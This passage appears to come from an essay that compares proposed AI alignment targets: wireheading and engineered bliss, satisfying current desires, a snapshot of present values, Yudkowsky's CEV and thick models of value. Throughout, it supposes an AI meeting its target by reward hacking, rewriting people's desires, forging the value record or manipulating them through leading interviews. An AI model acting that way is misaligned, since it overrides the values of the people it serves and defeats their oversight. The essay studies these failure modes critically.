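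BLTC Research (1999), Pearce's organisation, describes its proposal as raising the floor of ordinary experience while leaving people's ability to think intact. It contrasts the proposal, on an updated version of its page, with an AI that hacks its reward, because that reward is only a stand-in for what has value. But a definition of pleasure can be a poor stand-in too. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations. An AI told to maximise this gloss could add it to the sensation of lying still on the ground.

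Pearce also says that we never tire of pleasure itself, although we tire of the things that please us. His evidence is that animals and people don't tire of stimulating their own brains. This is stronger evidence for a lasting urge than for lasting enjoyment, a distinction he draws when he discusses dopamine.

Andrés Gómez Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) describes how wireheading could leave people stuck in one activity. He distinguishes fast euphoria, as from stimulants or exercise, from the slow euphoria of opioids or a massage and the "spiritual" euphoria of prayer, philosophy or psychedelic drugs. The effects of drugs weaken with repeated use, and withdrawal brings on the opposite effects. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but fast euphoria also reinforces whatever a person is doing, so someone on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours and lose interest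 in everything else.

His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria dulls itself and makes another kind easier to reach. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are energetic in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. He also wants wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings, to keep learning and to be able to leave any state of mind. These requirements rule out Nozick's tank and answer the worry about local maxima. His data on how moods follow one another come from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. "Hopeful" and "relieved" often came between depressed moods and happy ones. This shows that moods follow patterns, but not that anyone could redesign them. He expects the research to cost billions of dollars.

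Gómez Emilsson wants wireheads to see the world accurately so that they can survive in it and earn a living. If an AI did everything for them, this reason would disappear. To keep his version of wireheading from turning into permanent bliss, he would have to say that knowing the truth has value beyond the pleasure and safety it brings.

### Whether desires make things good or only indicate what is good

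Much of the disagreement so far depends on how desire relates to value. In the debate about bliss, one participant denied that things are valuable just because we value them. They argued that a person with unusual wiring might value horrible agony, but the agony still wouldn't be valuable, because pain is bad because of how it feels. Another replied that what we value is valuable by definition. A third doubted this, and asked whether paperclips would become valuable if machines that loved them outnumbered us.

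If desires make things good, altering them changes what is good. An AI that made Marta want her brother to stay ill would have made his illness good for her, at least in one respect. If desires are only evidence of what is good, an AI that alters them learns nothing about what is good and makes its evidence unreliable. A LessWrong commenter explaining Yudkowsky's ethics argued that we could wirehead people to feel pain and want it to continue, but that their desire would not be evidence of what is right, because we would know where it came from.

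On this commenter's reading of Yudkowsky, what is right would be the same even if our brains were different. Creatures that had evolved differently would pursue something else, which the commenter calls "gleerp". An analogy from the debate about bliss helps explain this. Someone whose favourite colour is red invents the word "xylbiz" for red things. If they later come to prefer purple, red things are still xylbiz, though the word may drop out of use. "Good" could work the same way, so that our values determine what the word refers to and later changes in them don't alter it.

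One objection is that this merely favours our present values. Mutation, upbringing and culture alter our desires all the time, so another participant asked where one could find "the purity of human desire". The commenter answered by distinguishing two kinds of change. Sometimes we learn more about what we already value, which Yudkowsky regards as moral progress. At other times our values themselves change, which is bad by the standard of our current values. People who avoid violent films because they don't want to stop minding violence are guarding against the second kind.

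The answer is consistent, but a slaveholder in 1750 could have used it to dismiss abolition as a corruption of his values. To say that he was wrong by his own standards, we have to claim that his values, properly understood, already condemned slavery. That may be true, but we can't infer it from his desires at the time. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a way to tell a discovery about our values from a change in them.

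The evidence view doesn't rule out bliss either. A hedonist can treat desires as evidence of what will feel good, and our distaste for wireheading as misleading evidence left over from a harsher world.

### A record of values from before the AI acts

An AI that aims to satisfy whatever desires people have at the time can succeed by changing those desires, as several of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives showed. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why a very powerful AI would do so. People's preferences are often incoherent, and no world can satisfy incoherent preferences. People also want things that only one of them can have. If two runners want to win the same race, the AI can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy both by making them want to lie on the ground instead.

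The short post *generalized wireheading* describes a mistake that recurs in many fields. Someone who says "I just want people in the future to be satisfied" has set a goal that a population of easily satisfied "zombies" would meet best. The post's remedy is for the future to satisfy the values we hold *now*. An AI could do this by serving its user as they were at some point in the past.

Suppose the AI records on Monday that Marta wants her brother to recover, with a strength of 10. On Tuesday it could operate on her so that she wants him to stay ill, with a strength of 20. Leaving him ill would then score +20 by her new desires but −10 by her Monday desires, while curing him would score +10 by her Monday desires. The AI can't change what Marta wanted on Monday, so it gains nothing by operating on her. It could forge the record, but it would have a reason to only if it cared about the record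 itself.

The record protects her only from later influence, and it could lock in the results of earlier influence, as it would if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist. A company or an AI would therefore have a strong incentive to shape people's values before the record is made.

People's present values are also hard to record accurately. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and handed the man the one he had rejected. Very few of the men noticed, and those who didn't explained why they preferred that face. One man who had originally chosen a solemn face said, "I like her smile." Asking people what they value may similarly record reasons they make up on the spot.

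The most common objection to giving an AI a snapshot of present values is that it would freeze ethics. One commenter on *generalized wireheading* noted how far values have moved in the last century and said that enforcing today's values would be a kind of horror. The reply was that people in the past would be upset by our values, that we are glad to have ours, and that we should want the future to share them for the same reason. Another participant imagined human values changing in a cycle, with a thousand years of freedom followed by a thousand years of slavery and delight in hurting others. Few of us would want an AI to follow that cycle just because it was natural.

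To avoid freezing all of a person's values, the post proposes locking in only "meta-values", which are values about how our other values should develop. On Monday, Marta might want her opinions to change as she learns more, and the AI would then have to respect the change. But this makes her Tuesday opinions matter again, so manipulation is possible again too. Her Monday values would have to specify which changes count as learning. Most people have never worked that out, so the AI would have to infer what they would say if they did.

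### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, because he will be disappointed when he opens it and wish he had chosen the other. Yudkowsky also points out that Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

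If the helper can alter Fred, it can address some of these reasons without getting him the diamond. A drug could prevent his disappointment or his regret and leave him with an empty box. It couldn't make the empty box contain the diamond, or change what he would have asked for if he had known. An AI that had to respect these last two reasons would have to get him the diamond.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes converge. Yudkowsky defines three ways this can go badly for an individual. *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. *Muddle* means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance*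 is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would weigh how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people share them, so the strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might balance the weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent.

Extrapolation alters a model of Fred, not Fred himself, who can go on wanting box A until someone shows him the diamond. But the AI acts on the modelled desires, so whoever designs the changes to the model also shapes the target. Correcting a false belief about a box seems harmless. Yudkowsky's next example alters a desire, though Fred's own wishes call for the change. Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would reduce the hatred in the model, find that Fred would then be horrified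 by the plan, and conclude that murdering Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

Bliss is a harder test. Wei Dai suspected that you might want wireheading if you knew how it felt. To find out, the model would need to have the experience or something close to it, which might change what it wants, as heroin does to its users. One commenter gave this reason for not trying heroin or wireheading. Wei Dai and Sotala disagreed about whether the experience counts as knowing more or as being altered, and the designers of the extrapolation would have to answer that question before running it.

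Even so, CEV has a clear advantage over a snapshot. Yudkowsky wants an AI to discover which of our practices will horrify our descendants as slavery horrifies us, early enough for us to stop. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He criticises people who would program an AI with a few great moral principles and no way out if those principles are wrong. Under CEV, if our extrapolated selves didn't want the system to run, it would replace itself or shut down.

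Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should listen more readily to "no" than to "yes". If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy any. Such a rule would protect people from having their desires rewritten for reasons they couldn't follow, but the protection is not guaranteed. While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that CEV should be only a starting procedure for finding out what system people want. He moved the rules about influence to a list of things people might later choose, because building them in could make a better system too hard to reach.

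In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky said that if the system works, the collective volition makes the decisions, rather than being something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. Such an AI has no separate target to tamper with, but its designers still have to build an accurate approximation of the volition. If the AI could influence people before it studied them, it would extrapolate from the altered versions of those people. CEV therefore also needs something like a snapshot as the starting point for extrapolation.

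LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the main problems as the difficulty of building such a system and the possibility that human values won't converge. Muehlhauser and Helm are more hopeful about convergence. If one person wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may move closer together. This example works because the desires depend on factual beliefs, so it gives less reason to expect agreement between people who know the same facts but disagree about how much freedom to give up for equality. Muehlhauser and Helm also leave open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, and whether an AI could run the process without doing unacceptable harm.

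### Values with more structure than a ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that preferences represent human values adequately. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a criticism that also applies to CEV. Economists and philosophers have tried to make preferences a better guide to values by counting only informed ones, or only those that people have when they aren't addicted. But we can't tell from a ranking of options what full information is or which conditions distort a choice, so we also need a view about values that doesn't come from the ranking.

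They propose to do this openly, with what they call thick models of value. A thick model includes why someone wants something and how their values fit together, and it restricts what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

- It may concern what values are about, so that "acquiring wealth" doesn't qualify because wealth is only a means.
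- It may require a link to real situations or practices in which people rely on the value.
- It may ask whether the value holds up from many points of view, as honesty does.
- It may require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an error or omission in it.

The last restriction applies to altered desires. A person torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for others, which explains when each of the two matters. The person can recognise and explain this improvement. If an AI made Marta want to lie still on the ground, her new desire wouldn't correct anything in her love for her brother, so it wouldn't qualify. Models based only on preferences can't represent this distinction, so they treat even the abolition of slavery as a change of taste.

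Edelman and colleagues describe a trial of one such method, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who at first wanted to quote the Bible against abortion said, on reflection, that they cared about the girl's chance to talk to more experienced mentors. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

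This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wiser or that participants held them before the interview. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue with an AI, it is hard to separate what users wanted from what they accepted at the AI's suggestion. An interview that leads someone from a Bible verse to mentors may have uncovered a value the person already held or introduced a new one. Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem, and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

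### Who decides

The answers to the four questions depend partly on how designers specify the details, but the targets differ in where they are most vulnerable.

| Target | Could an AI meet it by altering desires? | By falsifying evidence? | By stopping all change? | Who decides what is an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss | Yes, and the proposal includes this | Yes, if illusions feel as good | Yes | Whoever defines pleasure |
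| Pearce's or Gómez Emilsson's engineered happiness | Partly, since new moods bring new wants | Not in Gómez Emilsson's version | No | Researchers, parents and perhaps the state |
| Satisfaction of current desires | Yes | Only if the AI relies on reports | Yes, if it makes people want nothing to change | Nobody, since every satisfied desire counts |
| A snapshot of values | Not after the snapshot | Only if the AI serves the record instead of the person | Yes, unless the recorded values favour change | The people in the snapshot |
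| CEV | Only if it can alter people before it studies them | Not if its model of people is accurate | Not unless our extrapolated selves want that | Programmers at first, then humanity's extrapolated wishes |
| Thick models of value | Only if the new desires pass the tests for a value | Yes, through leading interviews | No | Theorists set the tests and participants compare values |

Pearce recognises that his proposal requires someone to make decisions. In a world without ageing, he expects society to regulate who has children and which genes they get, although he finds the idea abhorrent to libertarian instincts. He also asks whether anyone may force others to keep suffering once suffering is optional. That is a fair challenge to people who would ban engineered happiness, but not to those who only refuse it for themselves. The question is less useful for decisions about children, who can't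 consent to either the old genes or the new ones.

A snapshot of present values gives the decision to everyone alive on a certain day. One commenter on *generalized wireheading* pointed out that almost no one alive a century ago is alive today, so values can change greatly without anyone changing their mind. A snapshot taken now would exclude everyone who would have brought about the next such change.

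Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and designed CEV to leave the decision to humanity. He admits that programmers still choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each of which humanity would approve if it came about. If so, humanity's approval of the final system couldn't show that the programmers had chosen the right starting point.

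Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere for others' good. He doesn't want a superintelligent AI to defer in the same way, since Fred could then order it to do something catastrophic. An AI running CEV would rely on a prediction of what people would agree to. In the debate about bliss, one commenter accepted that an AI might correctly predict that they would agree to wireheading, but still wanted it to ask them first.
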